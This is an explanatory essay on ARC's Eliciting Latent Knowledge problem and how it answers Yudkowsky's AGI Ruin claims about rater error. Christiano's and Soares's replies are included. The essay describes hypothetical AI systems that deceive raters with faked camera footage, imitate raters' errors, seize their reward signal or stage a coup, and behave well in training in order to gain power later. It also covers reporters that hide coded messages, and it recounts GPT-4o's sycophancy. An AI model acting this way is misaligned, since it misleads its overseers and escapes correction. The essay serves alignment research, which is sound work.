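# Eliciting Latent Knowledge as a reply to AGI Ruin's claims about rater error

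## December 2021: the problem of training a model to report what it knows

Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. The problem is how to train a model to truthfully report what it knows, including facts that never show in its outputs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, posed it in December 2021. Six months later Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He argued that an AI trained on human ratings learns the raters' mistakes, and that training cannot aim a system at facts its raters do not see. Christiano cited the ELK report in reply. Yudkowsky counted much the same difficulty among his reasons to expect failure,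 while Christiano had put the chance that a full solution exists at perhaps 50%.

The argument depends on how developers train models. A modern AI model is a neural network, a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. A procedure called gradient descent compares the network's output with a known answer, computes an error score (the loss) and shifts each number slightly in the direction that lowers the score. Developers repeat this many times. Many tasks, such as writing a summary or giving advice, have no known answer and no formula for grading the output, so developers use the judgements of human raters instead. Often a second network learns to predict these judgements, so that training can continue on more outputs than people could rate.

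A rating records what the rater believed. Suppose a model summarises a long contract and leaves out a damaging clause. A rater who reads only the summary may mark it as excellent, and gradient descent then makes such summaries more likely. The gap between good work and work that looks good stays small as long as raters can check the work, but Eliciting Latent Knowledge concerns models whose work they can no longer check.

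### The vault and its cameras

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary building, the SmartVault, to explain the problem. The building holds a diamond, a camera, and many sensors and moving parts that people cannot operate well themselves, so an AI runs it. The core of this AI is the predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera would show afterwards. Raters watch predicted footage and judge whether it looks good. A search procedure then goes through many action sequences and picks one whose predicted footage would earn a good rating.

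Some action sequences swap the diamond for a convincing fake, or put a screen with a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The predicted footage shows a diamond, and the raters approve. More cameras would make the trick harder, and ARC does not object to adding them, but a sufficiently skilled planner might defeat any given set. ARC also dislikes the idea of a world in which people keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI.

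Yet the predictor correctly forecast that the camera would keep showing a diamond after the swap, so its internal computation must somehow reflect the swap. This is latent knowledge, meaning something the model represents about the world but does not show in its outputs. ARC has no formal definition of "knows". Its informal criteria include whether some feature of the computation reliably tracks the fact and whether that feature helps the model predict well.

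ARC's first idea is to attach a second output, the reporter, to the predictor. The reporter reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train it on simple scenes, where raters can be confident of the answer, and hope that it still answers honestly in scenes that raters cannot follow. ARC finds this plausible at first sight, but two very different reporters would pass the training.

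Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a web of variables in which probabilities link each one to those it depends on. Someone who knows the values of a few variables can infer the rest. The human's net might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space.

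The direct translator is the reporter ARC wants. It searches the predictor's points for the diamond and looks up which human category covers that location. The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a person would conclude, then outputs that conclusion. In easy scenes, the two give identical answers when asked whether the diamond is still there. After an undetectable theft, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

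### Bad labels, then perfect ones

An example with invented numbers shows one way in which training can produce the human simulator. Suppose the training set holds 10,000 clips, each labelled "safe" or "stolen" by a rater. In 100 of them, a thief has left a fake so good that the raters marked the clip "safe". The direct translator answers "stolen" for those clips, so it disagrees with 1% of the labels. The human simulator answers as the raters did and disagrees with none. Gradient descent reduces disagreement with the labels, so it pushes the reporter towards the simulator. More data of the same quality would not help, because with a million clips the translator would disagree with 10,000 labels and the simulator with none.

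Christiano and colleagues credit an earlier essay by Yudkowsky, "Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger", with essentially the same counterexample, and note that he put more weight on bad data than they do. The essay argued that the best possible classifier of the labels will always model the person who pressed the labelling button.

ARC regards bad labels as the easier half of the problem. Developers could penalise only answers that a rater confidently rejects. They could train a second AI to point out how a rater might have been fooled. They could also look for the few clips with an outsized influence on the reporter, then relabel or discard them. ARC thinks an error rate of one in a billion may be achievable with "realistic levels of care and paranoia", but it offers no experiment to support the figure, which is best read as a guess.

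Without the 100 bad clips, both reporters match every label on the remaining 9,900 and have the same loss. Which one training produces then depends on the learning procedure's inductive bias, its tendency to arrive at some kinds of solution more readily than others with equal loss, such as those that take less information to specify or less time to run. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the outcome to a coin flip, which isn't strictly accurate because of this bias.

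Suppose training favors whichever model has the shorter description. The human simulator needs a whole model of how a person reasons from footage, which might take 10 million bits. The translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's variables to human concepts. For a small predictor, that might take 1 million bits, so training favors the translator. But as the predictor grows, its representation of the vault becomes more detailed and less familiar to humans, and the dictionary grows too, say to 100 million bits. The simulator still takes 10 million because the people it imitates have not changed. Training then favors the simulator, even if every label is correct.

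These figures also help explain why ARC worried more about the tie than about the bad labels. Recording which 100 of the 10,000 clips are mislabelled takes only about 800 bits. With the small predictor, a learner that measured both exceptions and description length in bits would keep the translator and list the 100 labels as exceptions, since switching to the simulator would take 9 million bits more. Christiano and colleagues argue more generally that a training method that favours the honest reporter on perfect data would also tolerate some rater error. With the large predictor, the learner would favour the simulator even if every label were correct.

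The report gives a more exact example of the same effect using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by three simple rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The humans in the example see only the total number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and have learned to recognise a handful of objects by how those counts change. A translator has to store the exact cell pattern behind each object, so its size grows in proportion to the number of cells. A simulator has to store only how the objects behave, so its size grows more slowly, and it is the smaller program once the objects are large enough.

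ARC calls the underlying task ontology identification, which means matching the concepts in a model's picture of the world to human concepts. In a simple case, the human thinks in terms of solid objects and the AI in terms of atoms. ARC worries most about messier mismatches, where the model's internal variables correspond to nothing a person would recognise as a concept, and points out that people already can't describe much of the computation inside existing language models. Eliciting Latent Knowledge also acknowledges that MIRI researchers were interested in this problem long before ARC was. ARC could not say how much of ELK's remaining difficulty comes from ontology identification; it might be 50% or 5%. The rest would come largely from models that run their own learning or planning inside the network, a case the report mostly postpones.

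### Builder and breaker

ARC works on ELK as a game between a builder and a breaker, and one researcher can play both roles. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a possible world in which the strategy might fail, including how the predictor reasons there. The builder says which reporter the strategy ought to produce in that world, and the breaker names a bad reporter it could produce instead. The builder may then argue that the breaker's story is inconsistent. If that fails, the builder needs a new strategy.

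In a valid counterexample, the model understands the question and knows the correct answer, but gives one that is plainly wrong. Borderline cases do not count. ARC requires a correct answer on whether the diamond has left the room, but not on whether a strawberry that an AI assembled atom by atom is "really" a strawberry.

The strategy must also use only a little more computation than ordinary training, since developers in a hurry would otherwise skip it.

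The breaker defeats a strategy by describing any coherent world in which it fails, however unlikely that world is and however alien the model's concepts are. This requirement makes the problem worst-case ELK. Christiano and colleagues give both a safety reason and a practical reason for it. A method that depends on people being able to outwit the AI could stop working soon after AI passes human level, with little warning and little time to find another. And a researcher can test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to build one.

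A strategy's defeat in this game is little evidence about how it would perform on any existing network. The baseline strategy, which is to train on easy questions and hope the model also answers hard ones honestly, loses at once, but Eliciting Latent Knowledge says it might still work in practice.

The natural first fix is to help the raters. Suppose a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the other raters, and then supplies the labels. If the camera software has a hundred weaknesses and the operator exploits number 9, an observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 will see nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer will therefore contradict the operator's correct label. The breaker responds with a better imitator that checks for everything a human could have thought of, including all hundred weaknesses. It fails only on tricks beyond human knowledge, such as an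 attack through a property of transistors that no one understands.

So the builder adds AI assistants, which run experiments, explain what they find and widen what the raters can grasp. ARC grants, for the sake of argument, that the assistants are honest. The breaker answers that gradient descent may acquire knowledge with less compute than any process that has to explain itself. A network that predicts how a protein folds, as DeepMind's AlphaFold does, may take far less compute to train than one that can also tell a biologist why. With a fixed amount of compute, then, the predictor may always have knowledge that the best-assisted rater lacks, and a reporter that imitates that rater would pass every test in training. ARC concluded from this that better data alone would probably not solve ELK, and that a strategy would likely need to score the model's internal structure as well as its answers.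 It gave entrants this advice in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the rules of a public contest it opened in January 2022. ARC had therefore already conceded a good part of what Yudkowsky argued that June about learning from raters.

Scoring the structure could mean penalizing complexity, but the invented bit counts showed that this fails because the translator is more complex than the simulator when the predictor is large enough. Penalizing computing time does somewhat better. To answer even one question, the simulator must run a person's whole chain of inference, whereas the translator can look the answer up in work the predictor has already done. If the predictor has 10 trillion variables, looking things up becomes slow too, but the time saved by reusing the predictor's work may also grow. The breaker must therefore also assume that the training questions never require really hard inference,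 so that the simulator's running time stays fixed while the translator's keeps rising. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a clever set of questions that breaks this assumption, and they call the counterexample much more hopeful than the earlier ones.

ARC was most excited about a vaguer approach. Both reporters give consistent answers, but for different reasons: the translator because the predictor's own model is consistent, and the simulator because it searches for a story a person would accept. A training method that could detect the reason might distinguish the two reporters. ARC had no definition of a "reason" at this stage, but the idea later contributed to its work on mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags cases where a good-looking output has a different internal cause than it had in training.

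### The 2022 contest

Many contest entrants proposed another structural idea, rewarding reporters whose answers vary. Two worlds could have identical footage even though the diamond is safe in one and a thief has hacked the camera in the other. The simulator answers "yes" in both, while the translator answers "yes" in the first and "no" in the second. A bonus for answers that depend on the predictor's internal state, beyond what the footage shows, should therefore favour the translator.

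The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* of March 2022 gives as a counterexample a simulator that uses the predictor's internal state as a random seed. The simulator lists the situations a person would consider compatible with the footage, uses the seed to pick one, and answers as if that one were real. Its answers vary as much as desired, but they have nothing to do with where the diamond is. If plain simulation takes less computation than translating what the predictor knows, this randomized version does too.

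Some entrants tried to fix this by requiring answers that a second AI could use, for instance to reconstruct the predictor's internal state, because random answers would be hard to use. Sixteen of the winning individuals and teams proposed this kind of fix. ARC's counterexample was a reporter that hides a code in its answers. When a question is about something no camera shows (ARC's extreme example is the far side of the moon), the reporter can answer either way without contradicting the footage, so it can use its choices to send a message to the second AI. ARC conceded that this counterexample requires a further pessimistic assumption about the world, and awarded the prizes for that reason.

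A proposal could win a prize without solving the problem, as long as it survived every counterexample ARC had published so far. ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The rules had offered up to $50,000 for a proposal that was new to ARC and either looked promising enough or required a new idea to refute.

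The Alignment Research Center (ARC) sorted about 90% of the entries into families and gave a counterexample for each, so ELK remained unsolved in the worst case after the contest. ARC was pleased with the number and quality of the entries, and several contained tricks or counterexamples it had not seen. Most, however, explored approaches it had already considered, and they converged more than it had expected. That could mean that there are few simple ideas, but it could equally be because the entrants all started from the same report, with the same vault and the same list of failures to get around. ARC both supplied the counterexamples and judged the entries, and it described many of its decisions as fuzzy judgement calls. Two months of proposals on paper are weak evidence that no solution exists, but they do show that the obvious repairs fail when counterexamples may assume the worst case.

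## June 2022: AGI Ruin's claims about raters and Christiano's reply

Three months after ARC announced its prizes, Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*. He calls each numbered item a lethality, and lethalities 17 to 20 cover much of what ARC had explored with its vault example. The edition on MIRI's website lists them among the difficulties of "outer and inner alignment". Outer alignment means finding a training signal that a system could safely maximise. Inner alignment means producing a system that pursues what the signal rewards, rather than some other goal that happened to score well in training.

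Some of Yudkowsky's claims in AGI Ruin hold for any process in which people rate outputs. The others concern the methods known in 2022, and a new method could overturn them. His wording usually shows which kind of claim he is making. He calls some points "a fact about the territory, not the map", and says of others only that nobody knows how to do something.

### Lethalities 17 to 20

Yudkowsky argues in lethality 17 that developers have no general way to put a chosen inner property into a system or to check that it is there. A loss function scores only outputs, so two networks that give the same outputs throughout training get the same loss, even if one shares its developers' aims and the other behaves well only to fool them. The difference may show only in situations unlike those in training. ARC's two reporters are a milder case of this problem. Yudkowsky restricts the claim to "the current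 optimization paradigm", so it could become outdated as methods change.

Lethality 18 concerns the reward itself. Suppose a person presses a button whenever an AI does well. The AI can get the person to press it by doing good work or by deceiving them, or it can replace them with a device that presses the button. The signal is the same in each case, so it is not a ground truth about whether the work was good. Yudkowsky adds that perfect inner alignment would not help, because a powerful system that wanted exactly this reward would seize the button. The argument applies beyond the methods of 2022, because any signal that passes through people or sensors can have more than one cause. However, it does depend on the system's power, since a weak system cannot replace its raters.

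Lethality 19 makes one claim about the world and one about methods. The first is that no known rule for scoring a webcam picture guarantees that everyone outside the webcam's view is safe, because any picture could come from a lethal world. The second is that there is no known way to use losses, rewards and sensory inputs to make a system aim at particular hidden things in its environment, such as the diamond itself, rather than at "relatively shallow functions of the sense data and reward". Yudkowsky allows that a system might come to care about something in the world by accident, as humans partly did.

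The claim about the world does not imply the claim about methods. Even if every rule that uses only camera footage is unsafe, a rule that uses other information might be safe. ELK is an attempt to use the predictor's internal state as that information.

In lethality 20, Yudkowsky writes that human raters make systematic errors, which he describes as "regular, compactly describable, predictable". The best predictor of their answers therefore predicts their errors too, and a system that learns faithfully from their feedback learns a distorted version of what they want. He calls this a fact about the environment, and it holds for any learner that predicts ratings well enough.

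It matters that the errors are systematic because a short rule can then predict them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters check 10,000 contract summaries for missing clauses and get 500 of them wrong. If the errors fall at random, a list of the 500 wrong labels takes about 2,900 bits and doesn't help predict the raters' label for the next contract, where the best prediction is still the correct answer. If instead all 500 errors occur because the raters never read appendices, a rule of perhaps under 100 bits predicts every error and applies to every future contract.

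This weakens ARC's reassurance that a method that favours honesty on perfect data would also tolerate some rater error. A learner could keep the honest reporter and add the short rule. It would answer truthfully about everything except appendices, where it would repeat the raters' mistake indefinitely.

OpenAI documented a case of this kind in a deployed product. In late April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), the company said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that its combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Small trials with users had looked good, although some expert testers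 had found the model's behaviour slightly off.

Favoring flattery is a regular and predictable error, and these users were acting as human raters. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, so we can't isolate the effect of the ratings. The case is also much milder than a stolen diamond replaced by a perfect fake, because people could see the problem as soon as they looked for it.

### What Christiano wrote about ELK

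Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, answered later in June with 19 agreements and 27 disagreements, the latter "mostly stated without argument". ELK comes up in the last disagreement, about who can do useful work. Nobody else had written a list like *AGI Ruin*, which Yudkowsky took as a sign that others were unlikely to contribute. Christiano replied that people were making more careful arguments about more important difficulties elsewhere, and gave the ELK report as his example. By his count, it describes at least ten difficulties "of the same type and severity" as the roughly 20 technical ones in *AGI Ruin*, and about half of them overlap with Yudkowsky's. He thought the other half were, if anything, more important, because they bear more directly on realistic strategies.

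When a commenter could not find such a list in the report, Christiano pointed to a footnote with ten examples "off the top of my head". He added that the report deals with one central problem and organises the difficulties around the solutions they defeat. The count of ten is therefore his own later summary, and "about half" is imprecise because he does not mark which items overlap.

Several of them match lethalities 18 to 20 closely. Item 1 is that an AI able to compromise its sensors can manipulate any goal defined by sense data. Yudkowsky makes the same point about reward in lethality 18 and about the webcam in lethality 19. Item 4, which is lethality 20 almost word for word, is that an AI trained to predict human judgements, or to score well on them, will eventually learn people's errors and keep copying them in new situations, with catastrophic results.

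Items 5 and 6 go further by assuming that the raters make no errors in the training set. According to item 5, an AI that understands the world already contains a model of people. Training can quickly repurpose this model to predict what a rater would answer, and the resulting system will copy human errors as soon as it is asked questions that people get wrong. Item 6 drops the assumption that the AI already has a model of people. It is ARC's case of the very large predictor, where imitating a person from scratch is still simpler than translating.

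The distinction matters when looking for a fix. A developer might block the route in item 5 by preventing the reporter from using what the predictor knows about people. Christiano and colleagues had considered such approaches and concluded that the reporter could still build its own model of a human, which might remain simpler than honest translation. They therefore focused on the version in item 6.

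It is less clear whether Yudkowsky had missed this. Lethality 20 is about the best predictor of human answers. Error-free labels remove the problem if that means the best predictor of the answers in the training set, but not if it means the best predictor of the answers people would give to any question. Christiano and colleagues had noted in a footnote about Yudkowsky's earlier essay that he might intend something like this wider reading. Even so, items 5 and 6 explain how training on correct labels would arrive at a model of the rater, which *AGI Ruin* does not.

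Yudkowsky does not list some of the remaining items in this form. Item 9 concerns actions whose bad effects stay invisible for years, and by then the world may be too complex for people to judge them. Item 10 describes a problem with penalising computing time. If the trained network searches for a way to answer questions, it may settle on a slow method because a slow method is quicker to find, and the penalty then no longer favours honesty.

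The ELK report gives Christiano's December 2021 estimate of a 25% chance of major progress within a year. In June he cites the report as a good description of difficulties, but he does not claim that ELK is solved. He also does not call ELK a well-posed attack on Yudkowsky's lethalities. That interpretation is reasonable, since the two lists overlap and ARC had presented its main contribution as a set of possible approaches and "a more precise discussion" of why the problem seems hard. But "well-posed" is a stronger term than "more precise", and ARC did not expect a formal definition of the problem until someone had solved it. In his reply Christiano also contrasts alignment with fields whose researchers pick problems that seem well-posed, and warns that nobody has made sure alignment is solvable.

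### From "hard" to "doomed"

Christiano concedes much of the difficulty. In agreement 14 he writes that there is probably no physically implemented reward function that people would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to maximise as hard as it could, which grants most of lethality 18. He hopes instead to use reward functions that get smarter in parallel with the system being trained. In agreement 16 he adds that an AI imitating someone who is trying to be nice would more likely learn to imitate the physical process behind the data than to be nice in general, and that gradient descent would actively favour the imitator because real data contain mistakes. This is close to lethality 20. One commenter who shared most of Christiano's views withheld judgment on this point, wanting to know how developers had trained the system before guessing whether it would learn imitation or niceness.

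Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about what follows from the difficulty. Yudkowsky does not argue that alignment is impossible. In the introduction to MIRI's edition, he supposes that people could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that work in practice. He is pessimistic because people have to find those ideas under time pressure and get them right on the first attempt that matters.

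In disagreement 11, Christiano answers that Yudkowsky's confidence rests largely on his own experience of working on the problem. Society has spent very little effort on it, so MIRI's failures are weak evidence about what a mature field could do. This argument supports uncertainty more than optimism, and Christiano accepts that the problem may well be very hard. In disagreement 13, he objects that Yudkowsky moves from "this technique does not immediately work" to "research on this technique will not help". To show that a line of research will fail, a critic has to consider every version that later researchers might choose. This is a fair objection to a confident forecast of failure, but it is not evidence that a working version exists, and nobody had found an ELK technique that worked in the worst case.

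Disagreement 19 concerns Yudkowsky's doubt that people could verify what a very capable AI proposes, such as a contribution to alignment research. Christiano thinks he is probably wrong, because in virtually every domain of practical research and development, checking an idea is "much, much easier" than coming up with it.

This is in tension with ELK, in which the predictor knows things that even well-assisted raters cannot find out. If people could always check an AI's work, they would need a reporter far less. Christiano largely resolves the tension two items later, where he explains that most points on his list, including the one about checking, are not among his central hopes. His research deals with cases in which almost everything goes wrong, but he expects much of humanity's chance of survival to come from easier worlds. Ease of checking is therefore a reason to think ELK may not be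 needed, but it does not show that ELK can be solved.

### What a working reporter would change

If someone found a method that always trains a direct translator, the clearest gain would be against lethality 19. Developers could use the translator's answers about the diamond to decide which plans to reward, so the training signal would be tied to a hidden fact of their own choosing. Any rule applied to camera footage alone would still be unsafe, but developers would no longer depend on such a rule.

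ELK would help with lethality 18 indirectly. Christiano and colleagues illustrate the danger with Cakey, a fictional AI trained on 1-to-10 scores for how delicious its cakes are. Once it is capable enough, Cakey stages a coup and forces everyone to score its cakes 10 forever. ARC's rough plan is to look for instructions that would let a person with AI assistants bake equally good cakes. Some of these instructions might be opaque, such as an order to run a particular physics simulation, and ELK would translate the simulation into facts people care about, such as whether anyone has died. The assisted person would then score predicted futures on such facts, and developers would train a new AI on those scores. ARC thought the translation step held much of the plan's difficulty.

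The plan also has today's raters judge a predicted future, instead of the people who would live in it. If today's raters score the forecast before the AI acts, the AI can't improve a plan's score by including a scheme to manipulate future raters into approving. This protection holds only while the AI chooses plans by those scores. An AI that learned to pursue the reward signal itself could still gain by seizing control of that signal.

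A perfect translator would also fail to reveal some manipulation, because ARC asks it only for plain answers to questions people already understand. In one of ARC's examples, a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips picks a ten-second advertisement, and five years later the person who watched it decides to spend their life making paperclips. Nothing in between looks wrong, so simple questions don't reveal the manipulation. ARC suggested comparing many advertisements the person might have seen. If nearly all the other versions of that person would dislike the paperclip outcome, something is wrong, even if nobody can say what. The AI would have to answer questions about what would have happened otherwise, and ARC thought it would take much more work to tell whether the idea was viable.

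Eliciting latent knowledge would reduce the raters' mistakes in lethality 20 that come from missing facts. For example, a rater who learns that the diamond is a fake would no longer approve of the theft. Mistakes in deciding what to want would remain. ARC proposed to ask raters only for modest judgements, such as whether people are safe and well, and to leave the larger questions to wiser people later. Small errors could still accumulate over a long series of these handovers, a risk that Christiano and colleagues considered "essentially inevitable" with or without AI.

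Lethality 17 would no longer hold in its most general form if a method reliably produced the translator, even where the human simulator scores just as well, because that method would put a chosen inner property into a system. But that property is honest reporting about the outside world, and ARC deliberately left questions about what the AI is "trying" to do out of the problem. A system trained on an excellent reward signal could still behave well in training in order to gain power later, and Christiano and colleagues state that their plan would not remove this danger even if carried out perfectly. They hoped that the same techniques would also help with this danger, since in both cases training has to favor an honest system over a dishonest one with the same loss.

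In the abstract of a talk on ELK, Christiano claims that eliciting knowledge, even if only in the most straightforward cases, would go "much of the way towards safely deploying powerful AI". This is plausible for lethalities 18 and 19, but less plausible for lethality 17 while the hope about dishonest systems remains untested.

### Turner's objection to lethality 19

Alignment researcher Alex Turner made a different argument against lethality 19 in the comments under *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He pointed out that most people care about things in the world as well as their own sensations, and that they keep caring when their understanding of the world changes. Children stay excited about animals after learning that animals are made of cells, and physicists still love their families after learning to describe the world with quantum theory. Turner thought that the genome probably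 achieves this with fairly crude reward signals. If so, the kind of process Yudkowsky considers inadequate produces values about the outside world millions of times a day.

Another commenter accepted the example but thought it answered only part of the lethality. A process that reliably leads people to care about dogs or tasty food shows that learned values can be about things outside the senses. But developers want to choose what a system will care about and then make it care about that. Nobody chose human values in that way. If evolution counts as the chooser, it failed, because people do not generally try to spread their genes as widely as possible.

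Turner explained that failure by arguing that reward strengthens whatever thoughts led up to it. Our ancestors never had thoughts about genetic fitness, he said, so reward could not strengthen them, whereas every child learns early what a person or a lollipop is. Developers might therefore succeed where evolution could not, provided they reward a system for thoughts it already has. He then asked whether the missing element was a process that people could steer towards a target such as "dog" or "cooperating with humans", and the other commenter agreed that it was.

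Turner's example is strong evidence that learning from reward can produce concern for things other than sensations and reward. Yudkowsky had not quite denied this, since he allowed for accidental successes and named humans as a partial one. The example does not refute his narrower claim that nobody knows how to train a system to care about a particular thing in the world. To use Turner's approach, developers would have to know which concepts a network already has and which of them a given reward strengthens. Finding that out requires much the same translation between the network's concepts and human ones that ARC was looking for.

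## From 2022: doubts from Yudkowsky and his colleagues

Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote ARC's report, said in the discussion under it that she understood MIRI to be "quite skeptical" that ELK has a solution in the worst case, and to have chosen a different aim for that reason. MIRI's Visible Thoughts Project collected stories annotated with the thoughts behind them, to encourage ways of building AI whose thinking resembles human thinking, which would leave a reporter with less to translate.

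Cotra described MIRI's opinion second-hand and gave no reasons for it. The two aims are also compatible, since a developer could make a model's thinking easier to read and still train a reporter on whatever stayed hidden. ARC expected its research to help in practice even if the worst-case problem proved impossible, mainly by suggesting algorithms and difficulties for researchers to examine in later experiments.

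### Alien concepts

One likely reason for MIRI's doubt is lethality 33 in *AGI Ruin*. In MIRI's edition, Yudkowsky writes that an AI does not build its thoughts from the concepts people use and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He argues that nobody knows what GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, is thinking, partly because its numbers are unreadable, but also because whatever they encode would probably translate badly into human thought.

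Christiano and colleagues' worst-case standard already allows for concepts this alien, so lethality 33 gives them no new counterexample. In it, Yudkowsky predicts that real systems will resemble ARC's hardest cases.

Christiano doubts the forecast. In disagreement 22 of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he suggests that AI systems may learn much of how to think by predicting humans, because that task gives very fast feedback. Their scientific knowledge may come from a process of inquiry that people would recognise, even if their minds are otherwise strange. They could also transform the world through speed and low cost well before they understood much that people do not. He calls the question very unclear and Yudkowsky wildly overconfident about it. Developers need a full solution to worst-case ELK if Yudkowsky is right, but can manage with something weaker if Christiano is.

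### Abilities that outrun training

ARC's standard handles lethality 21 less well. This lethality holds that a system's abilities will carry over to new situations further than its alignment will. Yudkowsky argues that this happens because the world corrects false beliefs but not bad goals. Suppose the vault's AI predicts that a door will close in two seconds, but it takes four. Training corrects the error, and the better understanding of doors is useful in other buildings too. Now suppose the AI aims to produce footage of a diamond instead of protecting the diamond. It scores well on every training case, so training does not push it towards the intended goal.

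Yudkowsky adds in lethality 22 that a fairly simple core structure explains why general intelligence works, whereas alignment has no such core for training to find. His evidence is that natural selection optimised our ancestors only for reproduction, yet their descendants used general intelligence to reach the Moon and invent contraception.

The contrast between beliefs and goals also applies inside ELK. New footage corrects the predictor, but no comparable signal corrects the reporter when no person knows the answer. ARC started from that difficulty, so its standard covers this part of lethality 21. The standard does less to address the sudden change Yudkowsky expects. In lethality 15 he argues that a fast gain in ability could break many properties alignment depends on, all at about the same time, and a reporter's accuracy could be one of them.

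In disagreement 9, Christiano rejects the picture of a sudden leap. He writes that no foreseeable way of building AI requires a big transfer from low intelligence to high, because developers can keep training as intelligence gradually rises. He also considers natural selection a weaker analogy than animal breeding, since developers can deliberately shape what they train. He thinks humans bred for friendliness would quite likely be friendly, at least across the present range of human behaviour. A critical reviewer of his post answered in December 2023 that people might learn to game the breeders' tests, and that friendly humans already exist while aligned superhuman AI does not. The analogies support different conclusions and neither involves a neural network, so they leave the question open.

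### Soares on the sharp left turn

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, turned this worry into a direct criticism of ELK in July 2022, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. He uses "sharp left turn" to mean the moment when a system's abilities begin to generalise widely but its alignment does not. Most of the post is imaginary conversations with other researchers, and he warns that he is probably misunderstanding their proposals in important ways. For ELK he imagines talking to Ryan Greenblatt, an alignment researcher who drew heavily on Christiano's ideas, because Christiano was on vacation when Soares last tried to understand the subject.

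In the plan Soares attributes to Greenblatt, developers train three systems together. The first is the AI they hope will become generally capable. The second is a reporter, which Soares calls the "ELK head", that reveals when the AI starts to contemplate deception. The third is an adversary that uses the reporter's answers to expose the bad behaviour to gradient descent, which removes it. Developers would not need a perfect measure of good behaviour, because they could stop misbehaviour as soon as the AI knew of it at all. The plan relies on the idea that gradient descent can decode any intelligence it can create.

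Soares doubts that gradient descent will produce all of the AI's abilities. Humans acquired most of their technological knowledge through culture, long after natural selection had shaped their brains. If an AI similarly improves by its own thinking, developers may be unable to correct it quickly through training, even when the reporter shows them the problem.

He also expects the reporter to lose track of the AI's concepts. He imagines scientists scanning mammal brains throughout evolution. They decode the visual cortex and understand fairly well what each animal sees. Then one primate species invents language and abstract mathematics, and the tools that worked on vision don't help much in reading its thoughts about topology.

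A reporter that did keep up would have to be quite capable itself, since it would need to understand an alien mind. Soares then asks what would keep the reporter honest through its own sharp left turn. He considers keeping it honest harder than building an AI that reliably fills the universe with diamonds, which nobody knows how to do either. Truthfulness depends on what the operators believe and on which translations of a foreign concept would mislead them, whereas a diamond is a particular arrangement of carbon atoms.

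Soares concludes that the plan is "assuming its way clean out of reality", and counts ELK among at least nine approaches that either assume the key problem away or hope to avoid it. This seems too harsh for ELK as ARC defined it. Soares expects John Wentworth's research on natural abstractions, the idea that facts about the world determine which concepts are useful to any mind, to fail too. But he praises it for attacking the right problem, because it tries to identify an AI's concepts in a way that survives changes in how the AI pictures the world. Worst-case ELK also requires a correct translation however the AI pictures the world. His criticism applies better to the three-part training plan, which depends on gradient descent keeping up.

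### Christiano's answer

Christiano replied in a long comment under Soares's post. He agreed that abilities might arise in other ways than by gradient descent acting on the whole network, and described four:

- The AI might search internally for ideas or strategies that work.
- Patterns of thought inside it might compete, with the most influential taking over even if the AI never judged them useful.
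- It might reason about how to think better.
- It might adopt entirely new algorithms.

To handle internal search, outer training would have to reward the AI for building a search that stays aligned, and would have to find such a search about as easily as a misaligned one. Christiano saw no reason why either requirement should be fatal. He tentatively thought that ARC's approaches would meet the first if they worked at all, but found the second hard to discuss without a clearer method. Competing patterns of thought seemed to him a harder problem. Developers might outdo them with a deliberate search powerful enough to capture their benefits, but he called this tough, though not obviously impossible.

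For the remaining two cases, Christiano hoped that an already aligned AI would try to stay aligned as it improved. He argued that if humans had cared about the amount of human DNA in the universe, they would have developed culture to serve that goal. An aligned AI could still fail by adopting a technique whose dangers it did not understand, just as people might build an AI that works against them. Christiano took that risk seriously but thought the AI would be working on the problem too.

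These answers make Soares's first objection less decisive, but an AI can help preserve its alignment only if developers have already aligned it. ARC's report had also mostly postponed dealing with models that do their own learning or planning, so Soares had picked a case where ARC had the least to offer.

On alien concepts, Christiano explained that ARC wants to keep the reporter up to date as training changes the model. He usually pictures a single step of gradient descent and asks how to find a good reporter after the step, given a good one before it, so the reporter never has to interpret unfamiliar concepts from scratch. He thought Soares was either repeating the point about other sources of ability or just saying that ELK might be unsolvable. He asked for a specific computation an AI might perform and an explanation of why a reporter would fail on it.

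Another commenter came closer to what he wanted by describing a language model whose weights no longer change but which can store notes and read them later. The model writes down hypotheses, tests them, records the results and uses them to write better instructions for itself. Over time the whole system might become much more capable without any further gradient descent, and it could keep its notes in a private code. A reporter trained alongside the original model would not have been trained on this later reasoning. Updating the reporter at every training step does not help, because there are no more training steps. The case makes Soares's worry specific enough to study, though it doesn't prove that a reporter must fail, since the notes still pass through a network the reporter can read.

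Wentworth objected to Christiano's request for concrete cases, arguing that stating the problem precisely may be the hardest part of the work. A researcher who considers only failures that people can already describe might spend years on easier ones. Wentworth said that similar trouble recurring across different proposals is evidence even before anyone can define it.

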